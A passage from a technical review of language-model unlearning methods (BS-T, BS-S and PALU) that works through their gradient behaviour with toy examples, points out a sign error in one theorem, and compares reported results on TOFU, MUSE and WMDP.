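As with gradient ascent, suppose that training can adjust each logit separately. For any fixed mixture $t$, the derivative of $\sum_u t_u\log p_u$ with respect to $z_v$ is $t_v - p_v$, so a training step changes the logit by

$$\Delta z_v = \eta\,(p_v - t_v)$$

A token's logit rises when the model gives it more probability than the mixture does, and falls when the model gives it less. Under gradient ascent, the mixture contains only the listed token, so every other token rises. BS-T moves the mixture closer to what the model already predicts, which makes the difference smaller and the push weaker. For an alternative among the top $k$,

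$$\Delta z_v = \eta\,p_v\left(1-\frac{\lambda}{P}\right)$$

This is still positive unless $\lambda$ is greater than $P$. Alternatives outside the top $k$ rise by $\eta p_v$, the same as under gradient ascent.

The table shows this applied to the five-token example, with $k=3$, $\lambda=0.2$ and $\eta=1$. The top three tokens have a total probability of 0.95. The last column shows gradient ascent with its step reduced by a fifth.

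| Token | Probability | $q$ | Gradient ascent | BS-T | 0.8 × gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.60 | 0.632 | −0.400 | −0.326 | −0.320 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.263 | +0.250 | +0.197 | +0.200 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.105 | +0.100 | +0.079 | +0.080 |
| D | 0.03 | 0 | +0.030 | +0.030 | +0.024 |
| E | 0.02 | 0 | +0.020 | +0.020 | +0.016 |

B's logit rises by about 0.197 instead of 0.250. Most of this reduction comes from lowering the listed token's weight to 0.8, which alone would bring B's rise down to 0.200. Only the remaining 0.003 comes from including B in the forget target.

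This happens because the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero under the model's own distribution, as it does for plain on-policy samples. If $q$ covers the whole vocabulary at temperature 1, it equals that distribution, so the extra term contributes nothing and the BS-T step is exactly $(1-\lambda)$ times the gradient-ascent step. With a smaller $k$, the extra term has a small effect, moving some probability from the top $k$ tokens to the rest. The size of this effect depends on $1-P$, the probability outside the top $k$, which is tiny when the model is confident.

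At the other extreme, when $k=1$ and the listed token is still the most likely, $q$ is just the listed token and BS-T is gradient ascent at full strength.

After four BS-T steps, the target has a probability of 0.070 and B has 0.763. These values lie between those for three and four steps of gradient ascent, so BS-T follows nearly the same path more slowly. It also has no natural stopping point, because the listed token's logit keeps falling by about $\eta(1-\lambda)$ per step even when its probability is close to zero.

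At $\lambda=0.2$ and $k=10$, the top alternatives' logits fall only if the ten most likely tokens have a combined probability below 0.2. In memorised text, one token usually has nearly all the probability. The condition is easier to meet with a large $\lambda$ and a small $k$ (Li and colleagues tried $\lambda$ up to 0.6 and $k$ down to 5), or in a model whose predictions have already become very spread out.

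All of this is a calculation from the definitions. Li and colleagues don't report it, and their own analysis reaches a more favourable conclusion.

### The sign in Theorem 5.2

That analysis rests on their Theorem 5.2, which compares the gradients of the two losses with respect to the logits. Using $\mathcal{G}$ for these gradients, it states that for every token except the listed one,

$$\mathcal{G}_{\text{BS-T}}[v] = \mathcal{G}_{\text{GA}}[v] + \lambda\,q_v$$

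The proof in the appendix derives $-\lambda q_v$ instead. It presents the theorem's version as following "after rearrangement", but no rearrangement can turn one into the other.

The mismatch arises because the proof starts from the ordinary cross-entropy, $-\sum_v t_v\log p_v$, which is the negative of the loss that BS-T minimises. With the BS-T loss, every gradient changes sign and the plus sign in the theorem is correct. But the theorem's separate formulas for the two gradients have the wrong sign for this loss.

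Even with the sign corrected, the theorem only gives the difference between BS-T and gradient ascent, so it doesn't settle whether the alternatives' logits fall. Training moves logits against the gradient, so the $+\lambda q_v$ term makes an alternative's logit rise by $\eta\lambda q_v$ less than under gradient ascent. Li and colleagues interpret this as pushing down the listed token and its close alternatives together, and their illustration shows the whole group suppressed without a new peak. But the gradient-ascent term for an alternative is $-p_v$, so its logit falls only if $\lambda q_v$ outweighs $p_v$, which requires $\lambda > P$.

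The theorem also omits a drawback of BS-T. When the listed token is among the top $k$, BS-T lowers its logit by $\eta\lambda(1-q_y)$ less than gradient ascent does. In the five-token example, the logit falls by 0.326 instead of 0.400.

### Why did the likely alternatives fall in practice?

The training curves suggest that BS-T is more than a slower form of gradient ascent. In the slides for their conference talk, Li and colleagues report that BS-T and BS-S "monotonically decrease" the log-probability of both the listed answers and their likely alternatives. Under gradient ascent and NPO, the likely alternatives first gained probability. A slower gradient ascent should show the same early rise, stretched over more steps.

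One difference is that the curves follow whole answers, whereas the calculation follows one token. An answer's log-probability is the sum over all its tokens, so the answer could lose probability even if "She" became more likely as the first word, because "mainly writes in English" could become less likely after it. Parameters shared across examples could have this effect. "She" may be an alternative in one listed answer and the listed token in another, so training raises its probability in one place and lowers it in the other.

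But both points apply equally to gradient ascent, and its curve did rise at first. Shared parameters could explain the contrast only if they amplified the small part of the BS-T gradient that isn't just a weaker gradient ascent. In the five-token example, the absolute logit changes from that part add up to 0.02, compared with 0.64 for the gradient-ascent part. Such amplification could happen over hundreds of updates, but the claim would need evidence.

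A temperature could make a larger difference. Li and colleagues mention that one can smooth the model's predictions, although their printed loss doesn't include it. A temperature above 1 makes $q$ flatter than the model's distribution, so unlikely alternatives get a larger share of the forget target and their logits can fall.

Smoothing can raise the listed token's logit when the model is very confident. Suppose that the five tokens have probabilities 0.98, 0.01, 0.005, 0.003 and 0.002, again with $k=3$ and $\lambda=0.2$. With $q$ smoothed at a temperature of 2, B's logit falls by 0.007, but the listed token's logit rises by 0.009. It rises because the mixture gives the listed token a probability of 0.971, less than the model's 0.98, and training pushes the model away from the mixture. Where the model is less certain, strong smoothing can lower both the listed token and a group of unlikely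 alternatives. So smoothing may account for part of the steady fall, but it would also protect the most firmly memorised tokens.

The optimizer and the retain loss complicate the comparison further. Li and colleagues train with AdamW, which divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. Multiplying the whole loss by 0.8 therefore hardly changes the steps, but multiplying only the forget term by 0.8 changes them by giving the retain loss more relative weight. When $q$ covers the whole vocabulary, BS-T with $\lambda=0.2$ is equivalent under AdamW to GradDiff with a retain weight 25% higher.

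The retain loss might even cause the fall. On TOFU, the retain answers resemble the listed ones in style, so training on the retain answers could also make differently worded answers about the forgotten authors less likely. Plain gradient ascent has no retain loss, so if the BS-T run included one, the two curves come from runs that differ in more than the forget target.

Li and colleagues tried retain weights from 0.5 to 10 for GradDiff, but its best aggregate score for the 8B model on the 10% split was 0.50, against 0.63 for BS-T. If the two methods were nearly equivalent, tuning should have brought their scores closer together. Either the small remainder has a much larger effect than expected for its size, or the code does something that isn't in the printed loss.

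A control experiment could separate these possibilities by running GradDiff with the forget term multiplied by $1-\lambda$ and the same optimizer, retain loss and number of steps as BS-T. If likely alternatives also fell steadily in this run, adding them to the forget target would not be the cause. Recording $P$ at each position during training would also help, since the printed loss pushes the alternatives' logits down only where $P$ is below $\lambda$.

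### PALU: a few positions, and logits instead of probabilities

*Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) introduces PALU (prefix-aware localized unlearning). Like BS-T, PALU targets the model's likely next tokens, but its loss lowers their probabilities more directly. It also leaves most of the answer alone.

PALU first needs to know which words carry the secret. A language model marks these spans, and Zhai and colleagues checked the result by hand, finding more than 98% of the marks correct and fixing the rest. On TOFU, only about a quarter of the answer tokens lie in a marked span. PALU then treats the tokens in three ways:

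- For the first $N$ tokens of each span, it applies the unlearning loss. The default is $N=3$.
- For tokens outside the spans, it keeps the model's predictions close to those of the original model, using the KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ.
- For the remaining tokens inside a span, it applies no loss at all, on the assumption that a model that misses the start of a name won't get to the rest of it.

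The unlearning loss takes the $K$ tokens that the original model found most likely at that position, and pulls their logits towards a common value $c$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{local}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i\in\text{top-}K}(z_i-c)^2$$

In the preferred version, $c$ is the average of all the current model's logits. With $c$ held fixed during a step, each logit changes by $-\frac{2\eta}{K}(z_i-c)$. The step therefore lowers any above-average logit in the top $K$, regardless of the top $K$ tokens' total probability. In the five-token example, B's logit would fall from the first step.

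B's probability may still rise for a while, because the target's logit is further from the average than B's and falls faster. But B can't become dominant, because the loss reaches its minimum of zero when all $K$ tokens are equally likely. Neither gradient ascent nor BS-T has such a minimum.

Zhai and colleagues understate the problem when they justify this loss. They claim that gradient ascent raises the probabilities of the alternatives without changing the ratios between them. If that were true, B in the five-token example could reach at most 0.25/0.40, or 0.625, but four steps of gradient ascent raise it to 0.857.

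The table shows their results for the 5% split of TOFU with Llama 3.1 8B and for MUSE with Llama 2 7B. TPO (targeted preference optimization) also focuses on marked words, but it works on all of them and doesn't flatten the top logits.

| Method | TOFU Forget Quality | TOFU Model Utility | News: forget KnowMem | News: retained KnowMem | Books: forget KnowMem | Books: retained KnowMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
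| Original model | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Retrained model | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| NPO | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| TPO | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| PALU | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.62 |

On TOFU, PALU keeps nearly all of the model's utility. The loss is even smaller with Llama 2 7B, where utility falls from 0.628 to 0.624. PALU does worse on real text, losing about 11% of the retained knowledge on the books and 16% on the news articles. On the news articles, it also still answers more questions about the forget set than the retrained model does. TPO keeps more of the retained knowledge there but forgets much less.

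These numbers don't show whether PALU or BS-T works better. Li and colleagues and Zhai and colleagues report the same scores for the original model on the news articles, but their NPO scores for knowledge of the forget set are 0.33 and 0.60, respectively. Differences in training and tuning can evidently outweigh differences between methods.

The position of the tokens used for training strongly affects forgetting. With Llama 2 7B on the 5% split, applying the loss to the first three tokens of each span gave a Forget Quality of 0.71 and a utility of 0.624. Applying it to all tokens gave 0.63 and 0.609, and applying it to three randomly chosen tokens gave 0.11 and 0.603. Training on all tokens instead of the first three therefore lowered utility slightly and did not improve forgetting. The effect of position fits the example of Hsiao Yun-Hwa, where only a change at the word "English" removes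 the fact. BS-T treats every token of the listed answer as a forget target.

Three tokens may not always be enough. With Llama 2 13B, using five tokens instead of three raised Forget Quality from 0.50 to 0.58, while utility stayed at 0.572, below the original model's 0.609.

The number of flattened logits also matters. Zhai and colleagues chose $K=5{,}000$, a hundred times the largest $k$ that Li and colleagues tried. When they set $K=1$ and applied the loss to the whole response, Model Utility fell to about 0.0001, which they attribute to probability moving to synonyms. That might explain poor forgetting, but damage on this scale must also spread through the shared parameters, as in the collapse after gradient ascent.

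PALU can also suppress the listed answers too strongly. Zhai and colleagues tested how well the model's loss separates forgotten examples from unseen ones. The retrained Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.36 and PALU scored 0.14. Lower scores mean that the forgotten answers look less familiar than ordinary unseen text, which can itself reveal the deletion. PALU also has nothing to suppress when an answer contains no identifiable secret, as in TOFU's replies that no information about an author is available.

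Even when PALU chooses the right word, it trains only on the listed wording, as BS-T does, so neither method trains directly on what follows "She mainly writes in".

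## Suppressing the model's whole answers: the sequence-level method BS-S

BS-S (bootstrapping-sequence) samples complete answers from the model and treats them as further answers to forget, so it can train on rephrasings that BS-T and PALU miss. But BS-S doesn't check what a sampled answer contains, so it may keep suppressing the model's most confident answers even when they no longer contain the content to be forgotten.

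### The algorithm

For each prompt $x$ in the forget set, with listed answer $y$, BS-S does the following:

1. It samples $N$ answers, $\hat y^{(1)}$ to $\hat y^{(N)}$, from the model at a temperature $\tau$.
2. It computes an unlearning loss $\mathcal{L}$ on the listed answer.
3. It computes the same loss on each sampled answer and takes the average.
4. It adds the two results, giving the samples a weight of $\lambda$ and the listed answer a weight of $1-\lambda$.
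5. It adds a retain loss, if there is one, and updates the model.

Without the retain loss, the objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BS-S}} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}(\theta; x, y) + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}(\theta; x, \hat y^{(j)})$$

$\mathcal{L}$ can be any unlearning loss. Li and colleagues normally use the BS-T loss, but also tested gradient ascent, NPO and WGA. In the one setting for which they show their tuning, they chose $\lambda=0.6$ and $N=4$, so the listed answer has a weight of 0.4 and each sample has a weight of 0.15.

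The pseudocode is on-policy, with new answers sampled at every update, and Li and colleagues describe this version as the one they implemented.

Li and colleagues also describe the sampled answers as "high-confidence generations", but the pseudocode doesn't rank the answers or discard any. Only the sampling method favours confident answers. A temperature below 1 has this effect, and so does nucleus sampling, which excludes the least likely tokens at each position. The calculations below show that temperature matters a great deal, but Li and colleagues don't list it among the settings they tuned.

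### Content that no single token carries

Every word in the title "The Village That Vanished" is common, and only the combination identifies the book by Xin Lee Williams. A model can hold such a fact as a chain of predictions, in which each word makes the next more likely. *Leak@k (2025)*, a study of unlearned models under repeated sampling, gives an example. Once the model happened to sample the sensitive token "1", it became much more confident in the tokens that complete the secret, such as "3" and "years".

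Suppressing the start of one chain can leave the rest of that chain intact, along with any other chain that leads to the same fact. BS-S samples whole answers, so it can train on those other chains too, but its loss applies to every word of a sample, including words such as "She" and "in" that reveal nothing.

### Unlikelihood training

Training a model against its own text is older than language-model unlearning. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, used it to stop language models from repeating themselves. Before this training, when their model continued Wikipedia passages by always picking the most likely next word, 44% of the four-word sequences in its text were repeats, compared with 0.6% in human text.

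Their sequence-level method gives the model 50 words of a passage, lets it write the next 100, and penalises only the words that belong to a repeated four-word sequence. For a penalised word $c$ with probability $p_c$, the loss is $-\log(1-p_c)$. If training can adjust each logit separately, each step lowers the word's logit by $\eta p_c$, so the reduction shrinks as the word becomes less likely. Gradient ascent lowers the logit by $\eta(1-p_c)$, which is largest when the word is already unlikely.

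About half of the updates used this loss, and the rest were ordinary training on human text. After 1,500 updates, the share of repeats had fallen from 44% to 14%, and perplexity had not worsened. Human judges preferred the new model's text to the original's in 71% of comparisons.

BS-S lacks both the fading push and the selection of words. Welleck and colleagues also tested removing the selection by penalising random words from the model's own text. The table shows the results on their validation data, again with the most likely word picked at each step.

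| Words penalised | Repeated four-word sequences | Different words used |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 43% | 10,600 |
| Only words in repeated sequences | 13% | 12,700 |
| Random 10% | 25% | 9,900 |
| Random 90% | 43% | 5,300 |

Penalising a random tenth of the words reduced repetition, perhaps because so many of the model's words were repeats. Penalising nine tenths didn't reduce repetition, and it halved the number of different words the model used. That setting is the closest of the four to BS-S, which penalises every word of a sampled answer. But when the same model picked its words by beam search, it repeated itself less than the original model and used more different words. Welleck and colleagues didn't explain why the results differed.

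### A theorem for answers sampled once

Li and colleagues analyse BS-S with the same three factors as Ren and Sutherland. Their Theorem 5.3 assumes that BS-S samples the answers before training and keeps them fixed. Let $\chi_0$ be the prompt with the listed answer, $\chi_1$ to $\chi_N$ the prompt with each sampled answer, and $\chi_o$ the prompt with any answer $y_o$ whose probability we track. One training step then changes its log-probability by

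$$\Delta\log\pi(y_o\mid x) \approx -\eta\,\mathcal{A}(\chi_o)\sum_{m=0}^{N}\omega_m\,\mathcal{K}(\chi_o,\chi_m)\,\mathcal{G}(\chi_m)$$

The weights are $\omega_0 = 1-\lambda$ for the listed answer and $\omega_m=\lambda/N$ for each sample. $\mathcal{G}$ is the push from the BS-T loss, and $\mathcal{K}$ measures how strongly an update on one answer carries over to another. A paraphrase that resembles several samples therefore receives a push from each of them.

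This formula holds for any weighted set of training examples, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. Whether a paraphrase becomes less likely depends on the values of $\mathcal{K}$ and $\mathcal{G}$, so the formula alone doesn't determine it. Li and colleagues also conclude from the formula that BS-S gives smoother updates and more stable unlearning, but neither property follows without further assumptions.

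They say that the theorem doesn't cover the on-policy version. When the model changes, so does the distribution $\mu_\theta$ from which BS-S samples its targets, and the gradient of the sampled part of the loss has two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim\mu_\theta}\big[\mathcal{L}(\theta;x,\hat y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim\mu_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(\theta;x,\hat y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim\mu_\theta}\big[\mathcal{L}(\theta;x,\hat y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\mu_\theta(\hat y\mid x)\big]$$

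The first term treats the samples as fixed text. The second accounts for how an update changes how often each sample appears. The theorem has no counterpart to this second term because it applies only to a fixed set of examples. Li and colleagues leave a theory of the on-policy version to future research.

Their pseudocode, however, doesn't compute the second term. It samples the answers and then takes the gradient of the loss on them, without differentiating through the sampling. The theorem therefore describes each step of the printed on-policy algorithm, with the newly sampled answers as the fixed set, but it can't describe how the samples change between steps.

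### Where the objective leads

The calculations below show how the two terms differ in a simple case, where the loss is gradient ascent, so that $\mathcal{L}$ is the log-probability of the answer, and BS-S is limited to its sampled part. Li and colleagues don't report these calculations, which use only the definitions of the losses.

With new samples at temperature 1, the first term is zero on average, because the average gradient of the log-likelihood vanishes under the model's own distribution. (*On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms (2025)* uses the same identity in reinforcement learning.) In the example with token probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.03 and 0.02, a sample picks the top token 60% of the time, and the step then lowers that token's logit by 0.40. The other 40% of the time, the step raises it by 0.60. These changes cancel on average, so the printed algorithm would change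 the model at random, with no average direction.

Including the second term changes this completely. The objective is now the average log-probability of the model's own answers, which is the negative of their entropy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\pi_\theta(\hat y\mid x)\right] = -H(\pi_\theta)$$

Minimising it means maximising entropy, and the whole average gradient comes from the second term. *TaylorGAN (2020)*, which trains text generators, derives the same formula for the gradient of entropy. For answers of a fixed length, entropy is highest when every token is equally likely at every position, so in the limit the model produces random text. The listed answer and the retain loss also affect the result of training, but the sampled part alone does not make a fluent answer without the secret more likely than a random string.

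Some unlearning methods maximise entropy on purpose. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models (2024)* trains the model to predict every token of the forget set like a randomly initialised model, which spreads probability evenly over all tokens. It also trains on the retain set. *What Should LLMs Forget (2026)* maximises entropy only at the tokens that carry the knowledge to be forgotten. This spares the surrounding grammar, which BS-S doesn't separate from that knowledge.

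With a temperature below 1, the printed algorithm's average update is no longer zero. At $\tau=0.5$, the sampling probability $q_v$ of a token is proportional to $p_v^2$, so the five tokens have sampling probabilities of about 0.83, 0.14, 0.02, 0.002 and 0.001. The average step changes each logit by $\eta(p_v-q_v)$. With $\eta=1$, the changes are about −0.23, +0.11, +0.08, +0.03 and +0.02, so the top token's logit falls and the others rise.

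At a sampling temperature of $\tau=2$, the samples are more varied than the model's own distribution, and the top token's logit rises by 0.19 instead of falling. Training would then make the model more confident in the answer it already prefers.

The next table compares suppressing low-temperature samples with gradient ascent on the listed answer. It covers the first token of the answer, where the listed answer and the samples share a context. The listed token is the model's most probable token, and each step is averaged over all possible samples.

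| After four steps | Listed token | Token B | Token C | Token D | Token E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probabilities | 0.600 | 0.250 | 0.100 | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| Gradient ascent on the listed token | 0.024 | 0.857 | 0.088 | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| Samples at $\tau=0.5$ only | 0.389 | 0.364 | 0.176 | 0.043 | 0.028 |
| Both, with $\lambda=0.6$ | 0.235 | 0.512 | 0.184 | 0.042 | 0.027 |

Adding the samples prevents B from taking over, which it does under gradient ascent. This result supports Li and colleagues' idea more clearly than the calculation for BS-T, where including B in the forget target made almost no difference. Adding the samples also slows the forgetting of the listed token, which still has a probability of 0.235 after four steps.

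The protection can fail when the listed token's probability is already close to zero. Suppose B has a probability of 0.95 and C has 0.05. With both parts of the loss, B's logit rises by 0.35 and C's by only 0.05, so B becomes even more dominant. Gradient ascent keeps pushing the listed token down long after the model has forgotten it, and this push outweighs the penalty on B.

With the samples alone, the probabilities keep evening out. The average step is zero only when all tokens the model can still produce are equally likely. Low-temperature sampling therefore leads towards the same random text as maximising entropy.

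### A small sample that never changes

The averages above assume new samples at every step. An off-policy version that keeps four answers for the whole of training behaves differently.

Suppose that three of the four samples begin with the top token and one begins with B. The first step changes the five logits only slightly, by −0.15, 0, +0.10, +0.03 and +0.02. But the samples stay the same as the model moves away from them. After ten steps, the top token has a probability of about 0.002, B has 0.37 and C, which isn't among the samples, has 0.60. If training continues, C ends up with almost all of the probability. Freezing the samples can therefore reproduce the squeezing effect by moving probability to an answer outside the sample.

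*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (2025)*, a study of reinforcement learning for language models, describes the same problem more generally. Penalising a fixed set of samples drives their logits towards minus infinity and eventually causes degenerate behaviour unless there are safeguards, such as early stopping or a penalty for moving too far from the model that produced the samples.

A frozen sample may also contain few rephrasings. In the example at $\tau=0.5$, there is a 47% chance that all four samples start with the top token. A model that has memorised the listed answer will often return that answer, which adds nothing to the forget set. A frozen sample also can't pick up rephrasings that become common later.

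*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* gives another reason to sample repeatedly. Fresh samples tend to be answers the model is still confident in, and suppressing these causes less squeezing than suppressing answers that are already unlikely.

### When confident answers no longer contain the secret

Fresh samples bring a different risk, which is that BS-S can suppress harmless answers. Suppose training has removed "English" from every likely answer about Hsiao Yun-Hwa, and the model now replies that she writes in Taiwanese. This answer is harmless for unlearning, but BS-S samples it, treats it as a forget target and suppresses it. If the model then answers "Chinese", that becomes the next target. BS-S would also suppress an honest reply that the model doesn't know, if the model gave it confidently.

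The five-token example shows this handover. With only the samples at $\tau=0.5$, B's logit rises during the first three steps. By the fourth, B is likely enough to appear often among the samples, so its logit starts to fall. The algorithm treats B the same way whether B begins a paraphrase or an unrelated answer.

As the targets drift, training can suppress what fluent answers have in common. Each new answer may state a different false fact, but most use ordinary words in a normal order, and training on each sample lowers the probability of those words in their contexts. The retain loss counteracts this, but it mainly protects answers to the retain questions. Stopping early also limits the damage, but a good stopping point for one question may be too early for another.

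*EEPO (2025)* uses the same drift deliberately, in a reinforcement-learning method for models that keep producing similar solutions to a problem. It samples half of the solutions and, if the model is too confident, takes one gradient-ascent step against them in a temporary copy. It then samples the other half from this altered copy. Each round starts with a fresh copy, so the unlearning steps don't accumulate, unlike in BS-S, where every update changes the model itself.

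A content check would remove most of the problem. Suppose that BS-S penalised only those samples that reveal the content, and let $R$ be the set of all such answers. With gradient ascent and new samples at temperature 1, the average gradient would be

$$\sum_{\hat y\in R}\pi_\theta(\hat y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\hat y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta\sum_{\hat y\in R}\pi_\theta(\hat y\mid x)$$

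The right-hand side is the gradient of the total probability of revealing the content, so training would lower this probability. Once the model no longer revealed the content, there would be no samples left to penalise.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning (2025)* shows that this selection works for another task. Penalising only the model's wrong answers to reasoning problems improved its reasoning and kept its answers diverse, as probability moved to other plausible answers. Reasoning problems have correct solutions, which make it easy to tell which samples to penalise. Unlearning would need a judge that recognises the secret in any wording, and any paraphrase the judge missed would not be penalised.

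One can also check smaller parts of an answer. *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training (2024)* uses text generated by the original model, in which annotators have marked the bad passages. It lowers the probability of the marked tokens and trains all other predictions to match the original model's. In "She mainly writes in English", this would suppress only the last word. In PALU, Zhai and colleagues avoid drift by using the frozen original model to choose which tokens to flatten, so the list stays the same throughout training.

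Li and colleagues could measure the drift by recording how many of the sampled answers still reveal the listed fact after each epoch. If nearly all of them do until training ends, the risk is small in practice. If most are unrelated to the fact by the halfway point, the second half of training mostly suppresses harmless answers.

### What the unlearned models answered

Li and colleagues show how Llama 3.2 1B answers four questions from the 10% split of TOFU after unlearning with BS-T, BS-S or earlier methods. The table summarises the answers.

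| Question | Listed answer | BS-T | BS-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsiao Yun-Hwa's language | English | The Taiwanese dialect | A long, garbled sentence that names no language |
| Translations of Aysha Al-Hashim's books | Widely translated, including into French, Spanish and Arabic | Available in many languages | Translated into many languages |
| Setting of Rajeev Majumdar's novels | South Asia | Nature | The oceans |
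| Another book by Xin Lee Williams | "The Village That Vanished" | "The City That Lights Out" | "The Streetpiece That Split" |

The clearest improvement over NPO is on the last question, where NPO's model still gave the exact title, while the BS-T and BS-S models gave invented ones. Both answers about Hsiao Yun-Hwa also no longer include "English".

The improvement is only partial on the question of whether Al-Hashim's books are available in languages other than English. Both models still in effect answered yes. Li and colleagues describe these answers as free of the sensitive details. The answers do omit the three languages named in the listed answer, but they keep its main point, which a model not trained on information about the author might well guess too.

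The BS-S answer about Hsiao Yun-Hwa begins as a readable sentence about practising what one preaches but ends in "translation agony-the-force-is-with-hers-win linguistic language". Li and colleagues acknowledge "some noise" in it but count it as a success because it avoids the original fact. Two of the other BS-S answers contain made-up words, "oriveness" and "Streetpiece", and the one about Majumdar has a grammatical error. The BS-T answers read more naturally, although the one about Majumdar rambles.

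One would expect this kind of damage if BS-S kept suppressing fluent answers after the secret was gone, but the examples can't establish the cause. Earlier methods also produced garbled text. After unlearning with RMU, for example, the model wrote that Hsiao Yun-Hwa's "routine mathematical literature lies in English". These examples also come from a small model. Gemini rated the larger Llama 3.1 8B's answers as more natural on average after BS-S than after the earlier methods, so BS-S probably didn't usually garble that model's answers severely.

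The four questions are also only 1% of the 400 in this forget set, too few to measure how often BS-S garbles an answer or removes a fact. Checking one answer per question can also miss a leak. *Leak@k* points out that most unlearning tests use only greedy output, while a user can ask the same question many times and needs only one reply that contains the secret.

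## What BS-T and BS-S erased and what they cost on three benchmarks

Li and colleagues compared BS-T and BS-S with GradDiff, NPO, RMU, SimNPO and WGA on TOFU, WMDP and MUSE. Training included a loss on retained data in every run. BS-S usually damaged retained abilities less than other methods that erased as much, but the damage was not always small. The table shows the scores for retained abilities, where higher is better, and the share of the original model's score that BS-S lost.

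| Test of retained abilities | Original model | Retrained model | BS-T | BS-S | Loss with BS-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU 10%, Utility, 1B model | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 11% |
| TOFU 10%, Utility, 3B model | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 7% |
| TOFU 10%, Utility, 8B model | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 3% |
| WMDP, MMLU accuracy | 0.58 | none | 0.52 | 0.54 | 7% |
| MUSE news, UtilPres | 0.555 | 0.560 | 0.460 | 0.477 | 14% |
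| MUSE books, UtilPres | 0.691 | 0.687 | 0.384 | 0.385 | 44% |

### TOFU

The TOFU runs lasted ten epochs with a batch size of 32. Each cell below gives Memorization (higher means more forgetting) and then Utility for the 10% split.

| Method | 1B model | 3B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.09 / 0.71 | 0.03 / 0.75 | 0.01 / 0.73 |
| Retrained model | 0.58 / 0.71 | 0.57 / 0.75 | 0.57 / 0.75 |
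| GradDiff | 0.49 / 0.56 | 0.47 / 0.52 | 0.45 / 0.55 |
| NPO | 0.58 / 0.58 | 0.58 / 0.66 | 0.57 / 0.70 |
| RMU | 0.59 / 0.57 | 0.44 / 0.74 | 0.55 / 0.72 |
| SimNPO | 0.35 / 0.70 | 0.28 / 0.74 | 0.18 / 0.72 |
| WGA | 0.47 / 0.62 | 0.42 / 0.66 | 0.41 / 0.70 |
| BS-T | 0.56 / 0.62 | 0.56 / 0.68 | 0.57 / 0.70 |
| BS-S | 0.59 / 0.63 | 0.58 / 0.70 | 0.58 / 0.71 |

BS-S comes within 0.01 of the retrained model's Memorization at all three model sizes, but its Utility is 0.08, 0.05 and 0.04 lower. It clearly beats NPO on the 1B model, where it keeps 0.05 more Utility. On the 8B model it leads NPO by only 0.01 on each score, and BS-T ties with NPO on both.

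That tie fits poorly with the argument behind BS-T, because NPO's 8B model was the one that still gave the exact title "The Village That Vanished". Either such leaks are rare among the 400 questions, or the Memorization score misses many of them. Gemini's ratings do favour BS-T and BS-S, but they depend on the similarity prompt with the contradictory scale.

A difference of 0.01 is also too small to rank methods. Li and colleagues report one number for each setting, with no spread over repeated runs. Their retrained 8B models give some idea of how large the spread might be. Utility is 0.75 without 10% of the authors, 0.67 without 5% and 0.74 without 1%, with no obvious reason for the dip at 5%. BS-T and BS-S also had more chances of a lucky score, because Li and colleagues searched 25 combinations of settings for each, against 12 for NPO and 7 for GradDiff, and picked the best by the same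 harmonic mean of Memorization and Utility that they report.

On the smaller splits, BS-S has a larger advantage over NPO in some cases:

| Split and model | Retrained model | NPO | BS-T | BS-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 1B | 0.58 / 0.72 | 0.53 / 0.55 | 0.53 / 0.57 | 0.54 / 0.63 |
| 5%, 3B | 0.55 / 0.69 | 0.55 / 0.60 | 0.53 / 0.62 | 0.55 / 0.65 |
| 5%, 8B | 0.57 / 0.67 | 0.49 / 0.57 | 0.51 / 0.67 | 0.53 / 0.70 |
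| 1%, 1B | 0.54 / 0.71 | 0.49 / 0.57 | 0.49 / 0.60 | 0.52 / 0.62 |
| 1%, 3B | 0.54 / 0.66 | 0.32 / 0.74 | 0.34 / 0.70 | 0.38 / 0.72 |
| 1%, 8B | 0.53 / 0.74 | 0.31 / 0.74 | 0.34 / 0.71 | 0.37 / 0.71 |

On the 1% split, none of these methods made the 3B or 8B model forget nearly enough. One likely reason is that ten epochs over 40 questions give only about 20 updates, compared with about 130 on the 10% split. The 1B model did forget the two authors, but its Utility fell from 0.72 to 0.62, at least as much as when it forgot twenty.

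This damage could be to retained knowledge or to fluency, because the Utility score is the harmonic mean of Model Utility and fluency. A classifier measures fluency on the model's replies about the forgotten authors. Suppose the original 1B model had a Model Utility of 0.59 and a fluency of 0.90, which gives a Utility of 0.71. A drop to 0.63 could mean that Model Utility fell to 0.48, a serious loss of retained knowledge, or that fluency fell to 0.68 while retained knowledge stayed intact. Separate scores would show which happened, but the results table gives only the combination.

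### WMDP

For WMDP, Li and colleagues trained Zephyr 7B, an open chat model, for 125 updates. The table lists the methods in order of MMLU accuracy. The ideal score on the two hazardous subjects is 0.25.

| Method | MMLU | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| RMU | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
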